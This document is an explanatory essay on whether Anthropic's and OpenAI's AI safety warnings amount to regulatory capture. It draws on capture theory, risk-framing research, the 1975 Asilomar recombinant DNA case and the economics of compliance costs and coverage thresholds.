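# Whether AI safety warnings are used to shape regulation in the interest of those who give them

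## The claim and what would count as evidence for it

In September 2026 the chief executives of Anthropic and OpenAI, the American companies that make Claude and ChatGPT, said their most advanced models were dangerous and needed regulation, as well as independent tests before release. Associated Press reporters asked what the companies had to gain, in a report that the Los Angeles Times ran as *Anthropic and OpenAI sound alarm on AI safety*. They suggested political goals ahead of the US midterm elections and money from the stock market listings that both companies were preparing. Anthropic replied that it had been calling for regulation for several years, and OpenAI replied that it had recently paused training of its most advanced models.

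The question belongs to an old argument about regulatory capture, in which regulation serves the regulated industry or another special interest instead of the public. Compliance costs can lead to capture because an incumbent, meaning a firm already established in a market, can spread the cost of lawyers and audits over large sales that a newcomer lacks. Critics think AI is prone to capture because the companies that warn of danger also build frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. They suspect that these companies adopt a safety framing, which presents AI chiefly as a danger requiring a particular kind of control, to get controls that would burden them little.

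### Three claims in one accusation

People who make this accusation usually treat three claims as one, though each can be true without the others. The influence claim is that whoever defines a risk (the framer) gains influence over the response. The benefit claim is that the response serves the framer. The intent claim is that the framer gave the warning to get that benefit.

A company's warnings could influence a law without benefiting the company. On 30 November 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, published an outline for a law to slow frontier AI. That night Representative Greg Casar replied that Congress should instead ban AI too powerful for humans to control, as Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* reported. If Anthropic's warnings helped such a ban pass, the company would have shaped a law that blocked its own future products.

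It is even more common for companies to benefit from regulation without having intended to. Kahn (2026), in *David Sacks says Anthropic’s Dario Amodei wants a ‘DMV for AI’*, a column for Fortune, concedes that large restaurant chains probably comply with regulation more easily than small restaurants do. That advantage doesn't show that the chains invented the risk of food poisoning. Someone who warns of a risk out of self-interest may also fail to get the regulation they want. Ya Libnan's *AI leaders beg* (2026), a reprint of an Axios article, found that Congress had passed no new laws in the eleven weeks after Amodei's first call for a slowdown in September, whatever his reasons for making it.

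None of the three claims implies that the warning is false. The best-known accuser is David Sacks, a venture capitalist who was President Trump's "AI czar" and now co-chairs his council of science advisers. In a May 2025 podcast, which Freedom Bunker's *The Man Who Saw Through Anthropic Before The Rest Of The World* (2026) quotes with admiration, even he called loss of control and widespread job loss legitimate worries. He accused Amodei of hyping them beyond the evidence because he had an agenda.

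A company's warning can be read as strategic, issued to obtain rules or a reputation that benefit the company, or as sincere, issued because the company believes it. Both readings can be true of the same warning. An executive may believe that a model is dangerous, notice that saying so is good for business, and say it more often.

### The accusation since 2023

The pattern dates from May 2023, when Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, told a US Senate subcommittee that AI could do serious harm and proposed a federal agency to license the most capable models. That autumn, two computer scientists responded by asserting the intent claim outright. Andrew Ng, a Stanford professor and co-founder of the Google Brain research group, said that large technology companies were spreading fear of human extinction to avoid competing with open-source AI. Yann LeCun, then chief AI scientist at Meta, accused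 Altman, Amodei and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind of attempting regulatory capture.

Sacks, Trump's AI advisor, made the charge on 14 October 2025, when he wrote that Anthropic was "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering" (Pietsch, 2025, *Anthropic Is Running a Strategy Based on Fear-Mongering*). He said the company was principally responsible for a "state regulatory frenzy" that was hurting startups. According to The Decoder's *Trump's AI advisor accuses Anthropic of "regulatory capture"*, he was probably responding to California's Senate Bill 53, a transparency and whistleblower law that the governor had signed about two weeks earlier. Anthropic was the only major AI company to publicly support the bill.

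Jack Clark, the Anthropic co-founder whose post had provoked Sacks, called the attack "perplexing". He said the company agreed with the administration in many areas and would have preferred a single federal standard to a state law. He argued that simple rules could help the whole industry if they included thresholds to protect startups.

The dispute resumed in August 2026 in much the same terms. Gavin Baker, an investor, said on the podcast that Sacks co-hosts that people he trusted had heard Amodei predict that Anthropic might one day be the only private company in the world. Anthropic flatly denied it. Sacks repeated that the company was using fear to obtain rules that only it could easily meet. Kahn reports that Amodei replied that Silicon Valley libertarians tend to equate regulation with capture, while people elsewhere see it as a check on corporate power. Amodei considered both views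 too simple, saying "it's complicated and really depends on what the 'regulation' consists of." He said Anthropic tries to write proposals that slow frontier companies down and give smaller competitors an advantage. Many of the rules Anthropic has favoured exempt developers whose revenue or training spending is below a set threshold.

This answer is better than a claim of good faith because anyone can check it against the text of a bill. But it is incomplete, because an exemption protects a startup only until it grows, and because Sacks had in mind a different kind of rule. Under pre-deployment approval, a developer may not release a model until an agency or a licensed tester has cleared it. Sacks compared this to a "DMV for AI", after the American motor vehicle offices known for their queues. The comparison seemed less exaggerated by late November, because by then Amodei's outline for Congress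 included government power to block training or releases. Sacks again called the plan capture. He said it imposed "fixed costs that big labs can absorb" but that businesses running many small custom models could not.

The warnings that prompted the Associated Press's question came between those two rounds. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) argued that AI companies must improve their models more slowly, and remarked that Anthropic's advocacy of regulation had long drawn accusations of hype, "doomerism" and capture. Harrison Rolfes, an analyst at the data firm PitchBook, told the Los Angeles Times that the leading companies were building a moat and "using the safety as the reason". The moat he described came partly from investors and chipmakers preferring the firms that looked safest, which could benefit a company even if no law were passed.

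The longest rebuttal, *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot* (Alexander, 2026), disputes the claim about intent. It points out that Amodei was discussing the danger of superintelligence in 2013, when he did not work in technology and neither OpenAI nor Anthropic existed. By 2017, as an OpenAI employee, he was worrying publicly about an arms race between developers. He hired an adviser who proposed a coalition of laboratories that would coordinate with an international body. The adviser later recalled that Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, could not see how this would help the company beat its competitors.

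That is good evidence that Amodei believes what he says about the danger, and some evidence that he favoured coordination before it had any obvious commercial use. It cannot show why Anthropic prefers one statute to another in 2026. Alexander also cites a 2024 survey of 1,580 AI researchers, mostly academics, in which over half saw at least a 10% chance of human extinction or a similarly severe loss of control over humanity's future. The survey is relevant to whether the warning is reasonable, but a company can still benefit from giving a reasonable warning.

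### Four kinds of critic

The critics all distrust the companies but agree on little else. Sacks and Baker speak for investors who want less regulation. They fear that an agency would slow American firms and let China take the lead. Baker adds that gloomy talk turns the public against data centres and makes business harder.

Makers of open-weight models have a narrower complaint. Anyone can download and run the trained parameters of these models, so their makers cannot easily recall them or control their use. As a result, these makers may be unable to follow rules designed for closed models. Meta was giving away such models when LeCun made his accusation in 2023. The opinion column *Claude’s cultish creators see AI doom* (Wilcox, 2026), published after Anthropic's stock market debut in November 2026, sided with the makers of open models and accused the company of casting suspicion on these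 models because they compete with its closed ones. These critics also have money at stake, so their claims should be tested in the same way rather than dismissed.

Timnit Gebru, founder of the Distributed AI Research Institute, and Meredith Whittaker, president of the messaging service Signal, want more regulation of AI companies, aimed at harms that people suffer now, such as discrimination and surveillance. They object that talk of future catastrophe draws attention away from these harms. Sarah Shoker, who used to lead OpenAI's geopolitics team, made a similar point in the Los Angeles Times report, saying that militaries already use AI systems to kill people, yet the conversation has again moved to existential risk. This is mostly the influence claim, which holds that a company gains when legislators spend their time on superintelligence, whether or not they pass anything.

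Some critics think the danger is greater than the companies admit. Daniel Kokotajlo, who left OpenAI in 2024 over safety concerns and now leads an advocacy organisation, told the same reporters that the companies' talk works to "dissipate and redirect" political will that might otherwise produce strong rules. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, thezvi allows that Anthropic sometimes does the right thing even when it hurts the company, but still finds its standards "woefully inadequate".

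Another objection does not depend on the speaker's motives. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) grants that Amodei's concern is genuine but asks why the head of the company that is winning the race, and preparing to sell its shares, should set the pace for everyone.

Investors say the companies want rules that are too heavy, while Kokotajlo says they want rules that are too light. They could both be right, since the same rule may be light for Anthropic and too heavy for a firm of ten people. But an accusation of capture depends on an idea of what good policy would look like, and the two camps have opposite ideas.

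### What it takes to prove capture

Carpenter and Moss (2014), in *Preventing Regulatory Capture*, take up exactly this difficulty. Daniel Carpenter and David Moss, both of Harvard, complain that observers allege capture far more often than they demonstrate it. They define capture as a process, or its result, in which an industry by its own intent and action repeatedly directs regulation away from the public interest and towards its own. Other interests, such as unions or activists, can do the same. Anyone who alleges capture should therefore supply:

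- a defeasible account of the public interest, meaning one specific enough for others to show that it is wrong;
- a shift of policy away from that interest and towards the industry's;
- action and intent by the industry, effective enough to have plausibly caused a good part of the shift.

The test requires that all three claims in the accusation against AI companies be true and that the public be worse off. A rule that Anthropic wanted, obtained and profited from would not count as capture if it also left the public better off. The industry must also knowingly push policy away from the public interest, so a company that honestly believed in its remedy would not meet the test even if the remedy turned out badly.

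Much of the evidence offered as proof does not meet this standard. George Stigler, the economist most closely associated with capture theory, held that one could deduce a regulation's purpose from its effects. Carpenter and Moss reject this inference because almost any regulation makes somebody richer. In one of their examples, the economist W. Kip Viscusi noticed that large textile firms stopped asking for changes to limits on cotton dust once they had complied, and concluded that they valued the limits as a barrier to newcomers. But inertia or broad public support for the limits would explain the firms' silence equally well. Anthropic's support for the California bill has the same range of possible explanations.

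Neither a motive nor a revealing document is enough to prove capture either. In an 1892 letter, Richard Olney, a corporate lawyer, advised a railroad president not to seek the repeal of the Interstate Commerce Act, because the commission it had created could be made useful to the railroads. The letter shows only that one interested man predicted capture, though generations of scholars have quoted it as proof. In *Detecting and Measuring Capture*, his own chapter of the same book, Carpenter (2014) adds that an industry's interests and the public's may coincide on some points, in which case a correlation between what firms want and what agencies do is very weak evidence of capture.

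Capture can also lead to less regulation. Carpenter and Moss call capture corrosive when firms make rules weaker than the legislature intended or than would serve the public interest, and they think most recent complaints about capture are of this kind. Kokotajlo's charge is too, as would be a charge against investors who lobby to prevent AI laws. Capture also varies in strength. When it is weak, industry influence reduces the good that a regulation does, but the public is still better off than with no regulation. Proof of some capture is then a reason to repair a rule rather than abolish it, and Sacks does not address this in his argument.

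The people who proposed this standard accept that it will miss some real cases. *What Is Regulatory Capture?*, in the New Rambler Review, calls it exceptionally demanding and notes that probably no case has ever met it without controversy. The hardest part to establish is the public interest. Carpenter, writing for ProMarket, suggests inferring it from statutes that Congress has passed, the president has signed and the courts have upheld. That works when an agency departs from its instructions, but it is of little use for frontier AI in the United States, where the dispute is about whether Congress should write such a statute and what it should contain.

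The available evidence divides unevenly among the parts of the accusation.

| Kind of evidence | What it bears on | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Theories of framing, interviews, analyses of policy texts | Influence | Whether officials would have reached the same view anyway |
| Experiments on risk framing | Influence, with cause separated from coincidence | Whether a change of opinion lasts until a vote |
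| Economic theory of regulation | Benefit, and when a warning is believable | Whether actual AI rules have the predicted effects |
| Lobbying and funding records, of companies and of their opponents | Action, and intent where private requests differ from public statements | Whether the effort changed the outcome |
| Company conduct after a warning | Intent | Whether the cost was high enough to deter a bluff |
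| Enacted laws and their coverage thresholds | Benefit, and the shift of policy | Why legislators chose those terms |

Judging whether a law is a case of capture also requires an account of the public interest, which the table does not include. A reader who thinks that AI may escape human control and a reader who thinks that delay will hand the technology to China can agree on every fact in the table and still disagree about a given law.

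## Theory: how defining a risk influences the rules made for it

Long before critics applied the idea to AI, scholars studying nuclear power and toxic chemicals argued that the way a risk is defined influences the rules made for it. In a much-quoted version of this argument, *Trust, emotion, sex, politics, and science* (1999), the psychologist Paul Slovic wrote that danger is real but risk is "socially constructed". Anyone who calls one technology riskier than another must first decide which harms to count and how to compare them. Because each decision favours some solutions over others, he called defining risk "an exercise in power".

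He used to explain this to his students with a joke about three umpires, according to Bennett's *Science News* article "Risky Business." One calls pitches as he sees them, another calls them as they are, and the third says, "They ain't nothing 'til I call them."

He drew on an article that Baruch Fischhoff, S. R. Watson and C. Hope published in 1984. They compared six energy technologies and found that their safety ranking depended on how risk was defined. They called the choice of definition a political act, because it expresses the definer's opinion of which bad outcomes matter most. But they thought people could make this choice openly by stating how much weight they gave to each kind of harm. Anyone who disagreed could then change the weights and see whether the ranking changed. Definers who have to state their weights have less power than those who can publish a single number without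 disclosing their assumptions.

Slovic's 2010 essay *The Psychology of risk* gives an example from coal mining. Between 1950 and 1970, accidental deaths per ton of coal fell a good deal, while deaths per employee rose slightly. Both can happen if each miner digs more coal. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 10,000 miners dig 10 million tons in a year and ten of them die. Twenty years later, with better machines, 5,000 miners dig the same amount and six die. Deaths per million tons have fallen from 1 to 0.6, but deaths per thousand miners have risen from 1 to 1.2.

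A government that needs a certain amount of coal might reasonably count deaths per ton, while a union leader might reasonably count deaths per worker. The measure they choose affects what they ask for. Mechanisation takes people out of the mine, so it lowers deaths per ton and the government can treat it as a safety policy. It does nothing to lower deaths per worker, so the union leader would still ask for stronger roofs and better ventilation for the remaining miners.

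Both figures are accurate, so the example shows that people can choose between true descriptions of a danger, not that they can make a safe mine dangerous by describing it differently. Slovic goes further and denies that "objective risk" exists, because even an engineer's estimate of the chance of a reactor accident depends on assumptions and judgement. The claim that defining a risk influences the rules made for it doesn't depend on his view, because two people can agree about everything an AI model can do and still disagree about which of its effects a law should address.

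In his best-known sentence on the subject, Paul Slovic wrote that whoever controls the definition of risk controls "the rational solution", meaning the option that looks best to someone who has accepted the definition. This claim is more modest than it first sounds, because legislators may not accept the definition, or may accept it and still vote for something else.

### From a definition to a remedy

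Someone who defines a risk makes a series of choices, each narrowing the next, starting with which harm to address. In *Brainrot*, Chalkidis and Søgaard (2026) searched the technical documents that seven leading American and Chinese AI developers published between 2022 and 2025 for mentions of various dangers. Hate speech came up from the start, and weapons and hacking came up more often in the last two years. The developers said very little about addiction to chatbots or the skills people may lose by relying on them. Academic researchers also neglected these harms. Only 10 of about 18,000 papers at the main AI conferences in 2025 dealt with threats to users' thinking or mental health.

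Chalkidis and Søgaard suspect that commercial incentives explain part of this, since the obvious remedy for addiction is using the product less. But they also point out that violent text is much easier to detect than a gradual loss of skill, and that companies attend to harms that the law already covers. If so, legislators and companies each influence what the other means by safety. They admit that their explanations rest heavily on their own perception, and a keyword search can find only what companies mention.

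After the harm comes its cause. Deborah Stone, a political scientist, studied how people argue about causes in "Causal Stories and the Formation of Policy Agendas", an article in Political Science Quarterly (1989). She sorted their stories into four kinds, which Maricopa Community Colleges' *Developing Causal Stories*, a textbook chapter, lists as accidental, intentional, mechanical and inadvertent. Suppose a chatbot gives a patient dangerous medical advice:

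- If it was an accident that nobody could have foreseen, the patient may deserve help but nobody deserves blame.
- If the company knew about the problem and released the chatbot anyway, it acted intentionally, and a court might punish it.
- If the chatbot did what its training rewarded, the cause was mechanical, and the company should change the training.
- If the company meant well but tested carelessly, the harm was inadvertent, and a legislature might require better tests.

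Stone noticed that a causal story assigns blame and can also give somebody authority as the "fixer" of the problem. If the danger comes from the poorly understood behaviour of the most advanced models, the obvious fixers are the people who build and study those models, many of whom work for AI companies. Officials will then need the companies' advice even if they never ask for a particular rule. If the danger is that landlords use a model to reject tenants unfairly, housing lawyers and tenants' groups have at least as good a claim to be consulted.

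The last choice in defining a risk is which remedies to consider. E. E. Schattschneider, an American political scientist, called the definition of the alternatives "the supreme instrument of power", as quoted by Quotewise. His 1960 book *The Semi-Sovereign People* developed the idea of agenda-setting, according to *E. E. Schattschneider*, a handbook chapter on the book. Issues compete for space on a crowded political agenda, so people who get to choose between two options have usually lost several others already. The US National Academies give the example of a 1970s comparison of coal with nuclear power that did not consider slowing the growth in demand for electricity. This omission meant that neither industry could lose the comparison to measures such as home insulation.

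Robert Entman, a communication scholar, grouped these choices under the name "framing". In *Framing*, Entman (1993) defines it as selecting some aspects of something and making them more noticeable, to promote a particular definition of the problem, an account of its cause, a moral judgement or a remedy. During the cold war, American news reports treated certain foreign civil wars as problems, blamed communist rebels, condemned them as atheistic aggressors and recommended support for the other side. A reader who accepted this description would find it hard to object to the recommendation.

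Frames can also sustain themselves. Before the Gulf War of 1991, American leaders debated whether to attack Iraq soon or try sanctions first. Hardly any proposed negotiation, so journalists gave it little coverage, it gained few supporters, and the leaders felt no pressure to consider it. A debate over whether the government should license frontier models or leave them alone could likewise exclude other options, such as a ban, stricter liability for harm or the break-up of large companies.

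Entman adds that people frame things unconsciously as well as consciously, so AI companies could have the influence they are accused of without intending it. An executive who spends his days among people worried about superintelligence may present it as the main danger because it is what he thinks about. His description could narrow the debate just as much as a calculated one.

In the 1990s, Barry Buzan, Ole Wæver and Jaap de Wilde developed the theory of securitization, an especially powerful way of framing an issue. A speaker presents the issue as a threat to the survival of a state or some other valued thing, and argues that the threat justifies exceptional measures, such as secrecy or emergency powers. If the audience agrees, the issue is no longer handled through ordinary politics, and the government can do things it could not otherwise defend. The theory is about how people come to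 treat an issue as a threat, and deliberately leaves open whether the threat is real.

Warnings of human extinction plainly take this form, but the measures the companies have asked for fit it less well. Most of them, such as published safety plans and independent tests, are ordinary regulation of the kind that governments apply to medicines and aircraft. A government power to halt the training of a model is closer to an exceptional measure, though a legislature that debated and passed it would still be practising normal politics.

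### One model described in four ways

Suppose an American company is about to release a model that can write software, answer medical questions and screen job applicants. People could truthfully describe the model as a possible step towards human extinction, a national-security asset, a source of discrimination or a product with defects. The table gives plausible consequences of each description under American institutions, as illustrations rather than findings.

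| The model as | Likely regulator | Instrument | Experts | Who pays |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extinction risk | A new AI agency, or testers that it licenses | Tests and approval before release; power to halt training | AI safety researchers, many of them at the companies | Frontier developers, through tests and delays; makers of open-weight models, who cannot recall them |
| National-security asset | Defence and commerce departments, intelligence agencies | Export controls, security rules, government contracts | Military planners, intelligence analysts, cybersecurity specialists | Taxpayers, through contracts; developers, through lost foreign sales |
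| Source of discrimination | Civil rights and employment agencies | Bias audits, rights of appeal, discrimination suits | Statisticians, civil rights lawyers, people the model has rejected | Employers, banks and landlords that use the model; developers, if customers demand audits |
| Defective product | Courts and consumer protection agencies | Liability, warnings, recalls | Engineers, doctors, accident investigators | The developer and its insurers, after someone comes to harm |

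A company that cared only about money would not obviously choose to talk about extinction, because calling its own model a possible threat to humanity invites an agency to stop the release. It would do better to call the model a national-security asset, since the government might then become a large customer. Even describing the risk as discrimination might suit it, since employers and banks would bear much of the cost of complying with the rules.

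The extinction description has other advantages for the company. It makes the company's researchers the leading experts, and the rules it supports are hardest on makers of open-weight models, who are among the company's competitors. It may also draw attention away from the defective-product description, under which the company itself pays for injuries. This is part of Gebru and Whittaker's complaint that present harms are neglected. But the company gains that advantage only if legislators act on one description at a time. They can pass one law on discrimination and another on catastrophic risk, and a model could fall under both.

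### Scientists define a hazard at Asilomar

The most studied case of researchers defining the danger of their own work comes from genetics. In the early 1970s Paul Berg, a biochemist at Stanford, planned to put DNA from a monkey virus into the bacterium *E. coli*. The virus could cause tumours in rodents, and *E. coli* lives in the human gut. Other scientists asked what would happen if the altered bacteria escaped, and Berg postponed the experiment. By 1973 researchers could join DNA from different organisms and copy it in bacteria fairly easily, which meant that many more laboratories would soon face the same question.

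In July 1974 Berg and ten colleagues published a letter asking scientists around the world to put off certain experiments. These included giving bacteria new resistance to antibiotics and joining the DNA of tumour viruses to bacterial DNA. Berg's group also asked the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), which paid for much of the research, to write guidelines. Scientists generally complied, although no law required it.

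About 140 people met at the Asilomar conference centre in California in February 1975 to decide how the work could resume. Most were biologists, but some lawyers, physicians and journalists also attended. The organisers, who included Berg and Maxine Singer of the NIH, defined the hazard as the accidental release of a dangerous organism. Working from that definition, the participants decided to match the strength of containment to the estimated danger of each experiment.

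They proposed two kinds of barrier. Physical containment ranged from ordinary laboratory precautions to sealed rooms with filtered air. Biological containment meant using strains of bacteria too weak to survive outside the laboratory, so an escape would do little harm. A few experiments seemed too dangerous to allow under any available precautions, but most could go ahead.

The NIH turned these proposals into guidelines in June 1976. The guidelines were binding on laboratories that took NIH money but voluntary for private companies. Congress considered several bills that would have extended the controls, but many scientists lobbied against them and none passed. From 1978 the NIH relaxed the guidelines as researchers came to think the danger was smaller than they had feared.

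Susan Wright, a historian of science, argued in her 1994 history of the episode that the definition of the risk had largely determined the rules made for it. The organisers left biological weapons and the genetic alteration of human beings off the agenda. That left a technical problem that biologists were qualified to solve, supervised by the agency that was also the main sponsor of the research. Wright was also sceptical of the later agreement that the danger was small, because scientists had reached it largely at meetings about whether a weakened strain of *E. coli* could start an epidemic. That was a narrower question than whether the technology was safe for laboratory workers or in factories.

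J. Benjamin Hurlbut, another historian of science, focuses more on how people remember the conference. He argues that scientists and officials cite it as proof that researchers should identify the hazards of a new technology and that the law should follow their judgment. Citizens may then comment on the dangers that experts consider realistic, but have little say in which questions are worth asking. In 2017 AI researchers followed the conference's example, meeting at the same centre to write principles for their own field.

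Asilomar's defenders also have a good case. In 1975 nobody knew how dangerous the experiments were, and the scientists delayed their own work and accepted expensive precautions before anyone had been hurt. Berg later answered complaints about the agenda by saying that the meeting had to deal with an immediate safety problem and that other issues could wait until they became pressing. The guidelines let research continue, and no epidemic followed. They could also be changed quickly as evidence arrived, which would have been harder with a statute.

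The lack of an epidemic does not prove that the guidelines worked, because one would also expect no epidemic if the bacteria had never been dangerous. It also does not refute Wright's objection, which is mainly about the questions the organisers left out.

Asilomar is about as strong as historical evidence for the influence claim can be, because the same people defined the hazard and designed the remedy that the government adopted. The scientists also benefited, since they kept their research and much of the control over it. There is much less reason to think that they gave the warning to get this result, because they began by stopping work that nobody was threatening to regulate. The case would also fail Carpenter and Moss's test for capture unless someone could show that the public ended up worse off.

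The comparison with the Asilomar scientists is less comforting because AI companies have investors and sell the technology they warn about, whereas most of the scientists were academics with careers and grants at stake. The companies also have rivals with enough money to offer the public a different description of the risk.

### Rivals, audiences and governments

The scientists lost sole control of the issue as early as 1976. Harvard was planning a new laboratory for the research in Cambridge, Massachusetts. The mayor, Alfred Vellucci, took the published warnings at face value and asked why biologists who thought their experiments might be dangerous should carry them out in a crowded city. The city council imposed a moratorium on the riskier work and appointed a board of residents to study it. In early 1977 the city let the research proceed under the NIH guidelines, with some extra conditions.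 The city kept the scientists' definition of the risk, but scientists were no longer the only ones interpreting it.

The mayor's tactic fits Schattschneider's theory. The handbook chapter on him describes a struggle between the "privatization" and "socialization" of issues, in which some people try to keep a dispute among a few participants and others try to draw in a wider public. A warning of catastrophe makes a dispute hard to keep small. Amodei's outline for Congress soon drew in people who wanted an outright ban, and Sacks's side can answer it with a rival threat, the loss of America's lead to China.

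Audiences also have their own opinions, and Entman warns that a frame in a text may not influence its readers. Someone with strong views on civil liberties may oppose compulsory AIDS tests even when a pollster describes them purely as a matter of public health. Experimenters have measured how much such wording changes opinions, but the theory alone predicts only that many people will respond and some will not.

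Even official experts often fail to impose their definition of a risk. Slovic reports that the US Environmental Protection Agency spent most of its budget on hazardous waste because the public feared it, although the agency's own specialists considered indoor air pollution more serious. The specialists tended to judge a risk by the number of deaths they expected. Other people also cared whether a hazard was dreadful, unfamiliar, out of their control or a threat to future generations. Warnings about superintelligence describe a hazard with all of these features, so they may appeal to the public even where experts disagree about the odds.

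These reactions vary from person to person. Slovic describes a survey of 1,512 Americans in which white men consistently rated 25 hazards as less risky than white women or people of other races did. The difference came from about 30% of the white men, who judged the risks to be extremely low. This group was richer and more conservative than the other respondents, and more likely to trust government and industry to manage technology (48% compared with 31%). A description of a risk may therefore alarm some people but not others, and those it doesn't alarm may include many of the people who run companies and legislatures.

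Fear of a technology can also lead to different policies in different countries. When Slovic and his colleagues compared attitudes to nuclear power, they found the French at least as worried about it as Americans were. Yet France got about 80% of its electricity from nuclear plants, while Americans resisted building them. The French saw more need for the plants, had more trust in the people who ran them, and were more willing to leave the decision to experts and officials. If this applies to AI, a company that persuades everyone that its models are dangerous still won't know whether they will be lightly supervised or banned.

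A company that gives warnings also faces a problem of trust. People tend to find bad news more credible than good news, which gives those who warn an advantage over those who reassure. But Slovic also holds that no method of communication will satisfy people who distrust the communicator, and that a single lie or accident can destroy trust that took years to build. Accusations of capture are partly an attempt to remove the advantage that warnings have. A listener who believes that Anthropic is exaggerating for profit may discount its warning even if the evidence is sound.

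A company also cannot limit the alarm it raises to the products it has in mind. In 1982 someone put cyanide in capsules of Tylenol, a painkiller made by Johnson & Johnson, and seven people died. Slovic cites more than 125,000 printed news stories and losses to the company of over a billion dollars. He notes that such an event can damage a whole industry, whichever firm was responsible. A company that has taught the public to see AI as dangerous should expect similar damage after an accident with a competitor's model.

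The greatest risk for companies that warn that their technology threatens national survival is that a government will believe them. It may then conclude that private companies should not control the technology. It could decide who may buy the models, forbid their sale abroad, demand access for its armed forces or take over the laboratories. The companies that gave the warning would be the first targets because they own the most capable models. The US government has already taken action against Anthropic. An executive who wanted only a modest barrier against competitors would have safer ways to get one than comparing his product to a weapon.

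## Theory: how firms gain from rules, and what their warnings can reveal

A company can profit from a rule that costs it money, so long as the rule costs its competitors more or keeps new ones out. In the 1970s and 1980s, economists worked out how this happens, mostly by studying older industries such as trucking, oil and coal. Their theories explain why an AI company might want regulation, but they cannot show whether it also believes in the dangers it warns about. Another branch of economics studies how much listeners can learn about a speaker's beliefs from what he says and does.

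### Why an industry would want regulation

The modern theory starts with George Stigler, who argued in *The theory of economic regulation* (1971) that regulation is as a rule "acquired by the industry" and works "primarily for its benefit". Stigler listed four ways an industry might profit from the government's power to compel people, which no company has. The government can pay subsidies, keep out new competitors, hold back substitutes (butter producers would like it to suppress margarine) or fix prices. Carpenter and Moss reject Stigler's habit of deducing a regulation's purpose from its effects.

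Stigler thought an industry would usually rather be protected from new competitors than receive cash. American oil refiners benefited from quotas on imported oil that cost the country $5 billion a year or more. A subsidy would have been simpler, but they would have had to share it with every new refiner. Stigler therefore predicted that any industry with enough political power would try to control entry. The Civil Aeronautics Board, which regulated American airlines, had not allowed a single new trunk line since its creation in 1938. The agency that Altman proposed to the Senate in 2023 would also have controlled entry, by licensing the most capable models. Stigler's theory predicts that an established company would favor this sort of regulation, whatever Altman's reasons for proposing it.

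Stigler tested his theory on the limits that American states set on the weight of trucks in the early 1930s. Trucks were taking business from the railways, mainly on short journeys. If the railways influenced the limits, states where goods travelled short distances by rail should have had stricter ones. Limits should also have been looser where farmers, a powerful group, owned many trucks, and where good roads could bear the weight. The data fitted all three predictions, and together these factors accounted for about half of the variation between states in the limits for four-wheel trucks and about a quarter for six-wheel trucks. Texas and Louisiana limited trucks to 7,000 pounds if they served two or more railway stations, and so competed with trains, but allowed 14,000 pounds if they served only one.

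That is good evidence that an industry influenced a rule for its own benefit. But states with better roads also allowed heavier trucks, as one would expect if legislators wanted to protect their highways. Both private interests and public reasons shaped the limits.

A ProMarket essay marking the fiftieth anniversary of Stigler's article lists overclaiming as the article's first weakness. Stigler conceded that some regulations, such as heavy taxes on whiskey and playing cards, harm the industry, but he called them exceptions. People now associate the idea of regulatory capture with him, but he never used the phrase in the article, as Carrigan and Coglianese point out in *George J. Stigler, "The Theory of Economic Regulation"*.

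Conversable Economist's *Peltzman on Stigler on Regulation* (2022) summarises a less absolute version of the theory by Sam Peltzman, an economist who developed it further. He accepts that a regulation may improve health or safety on balance and still reduce competition. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) requires tests of new drugs, which large firms can afford much more easily than small innovators can. The Dodd-Frank banking reforms of 2010 aimed to make banks safer, but their cost drove many smaller banks out of business. If the industry had pushed for such a law, it might be a case of the weak capture that Carpenter and Moss describe.

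### Raising rivals' costs

A firm can also gain from regulation that keeps nobody out. *Raising Rivals' Costs* (Salop and Scheffman, 1983) describes how, when rivals' costs go up, they sell less and charge more. The firm can then raise its own price and profit immediately, even if every rival stays in the market. This is safer than trying to ruin rivals by selling below cost, because a firm that does so loses money at once and may never recover it.

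Hviid and Olczak, in *Raising rivals fixed costs*, trace the idea to a 1968 paper by Oliver Williamson about wages in mining. A mechanised mine employs fewer people per ton of coal, so an industry-wide wage increase raises its costs less than those of a mine that relies on manual labour. The owner of the mechanised mine might therefore welcome a union's demand for higher pay. A regulation can have the same effect if one firm can comply more cheaply than the others.

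Wages are a variable cost, which rises with the amount a firm produces. Much of the cost of a safety law is fixed, because a company needs roughly the same lawyers, audits and reports whether it has a thousand customers or a hundred million. A fixed cost gives a rival that stays in the market no reason to sell less, but a firm with small sales may be unable to afford to enter the market or remain in it.

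In a made-up example, an AI safety law costs every developer $5 million a year. That is 10% of revenue for a startup with sales of $50 million, which might be more than its whole profit, 1% for a company with sales of $500 million, and 0.01% for one with sales of $50 billion. Legislators can spare the startup by adding a coverage threshold, the size at which the law begins to apply to a developer. The table shows the effect of a threshold of $500 million in revenue.

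| Developer | Yearly revenue | Cost if the law covers everyone | Cost if the law applies from $500 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| Startup | $50 million | 10% | Nothing |
| Mid-sized challenger | $500 million | 1% | 1% |
| Incumbent | $50 billion | 0.01% | 0.01% |

The startup now has an advantage because only its larger competitors pay. The cost barely affects the incumbent. The challenger loses, because it pays a hundred times as large a share of its revenue as the incumbent does, and $5 million more than a slightly smaller competitor.

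The threshold also discourages growth. A company with sales of $490 million that keeps a fifth of each extra dollar as profit would earn another $4 million by growing to $510 million, but would then owe $5 million for compliance. Unless it expected to grow well past the threshold, it would do better to stay below it or sell itself to the incumbent.

An exemption therefore answers the complaint that a law crushes startups, but not that it protects incumbents. It is also weak evidence that the people who proposed it were not seeking an advantage, because Stigler's theory predicts such exemptions. He observed that small firms have more political strength than their sales would suggest, so they tend to get better terms. The oil quotas protected the industry while favoring small firms: the smallest refineries could import 11.4% of the oil they used each day, and the largest only 3.8%.

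Some laws define the threshold by the computation used to train a model instead of, or as well as, the developer's revenue. In *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, Ball (2025) warns that a fixed computation threshold that covers only the leading companies today will later cover smaller firms that may be unable to comply, because the most capable models of one year soon become ordinary. He would rather regulate the companies at the frontier than particular models.

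All of this depends on the cost being fixed. If the law instead charged each developer 1% of its revenue, the company with sales of $50 billion would pay $500 million and gain no advantage over the challenger. A mandatory delay that applied only to frontier models could help smaller rivals by giving them time to catch up. Amodei's reply to Sacks, that everything depends on what the regulation consists of, is correct as economics, but it doesn't show that Anthropic's own proposals avoid giving large developers an advantage.

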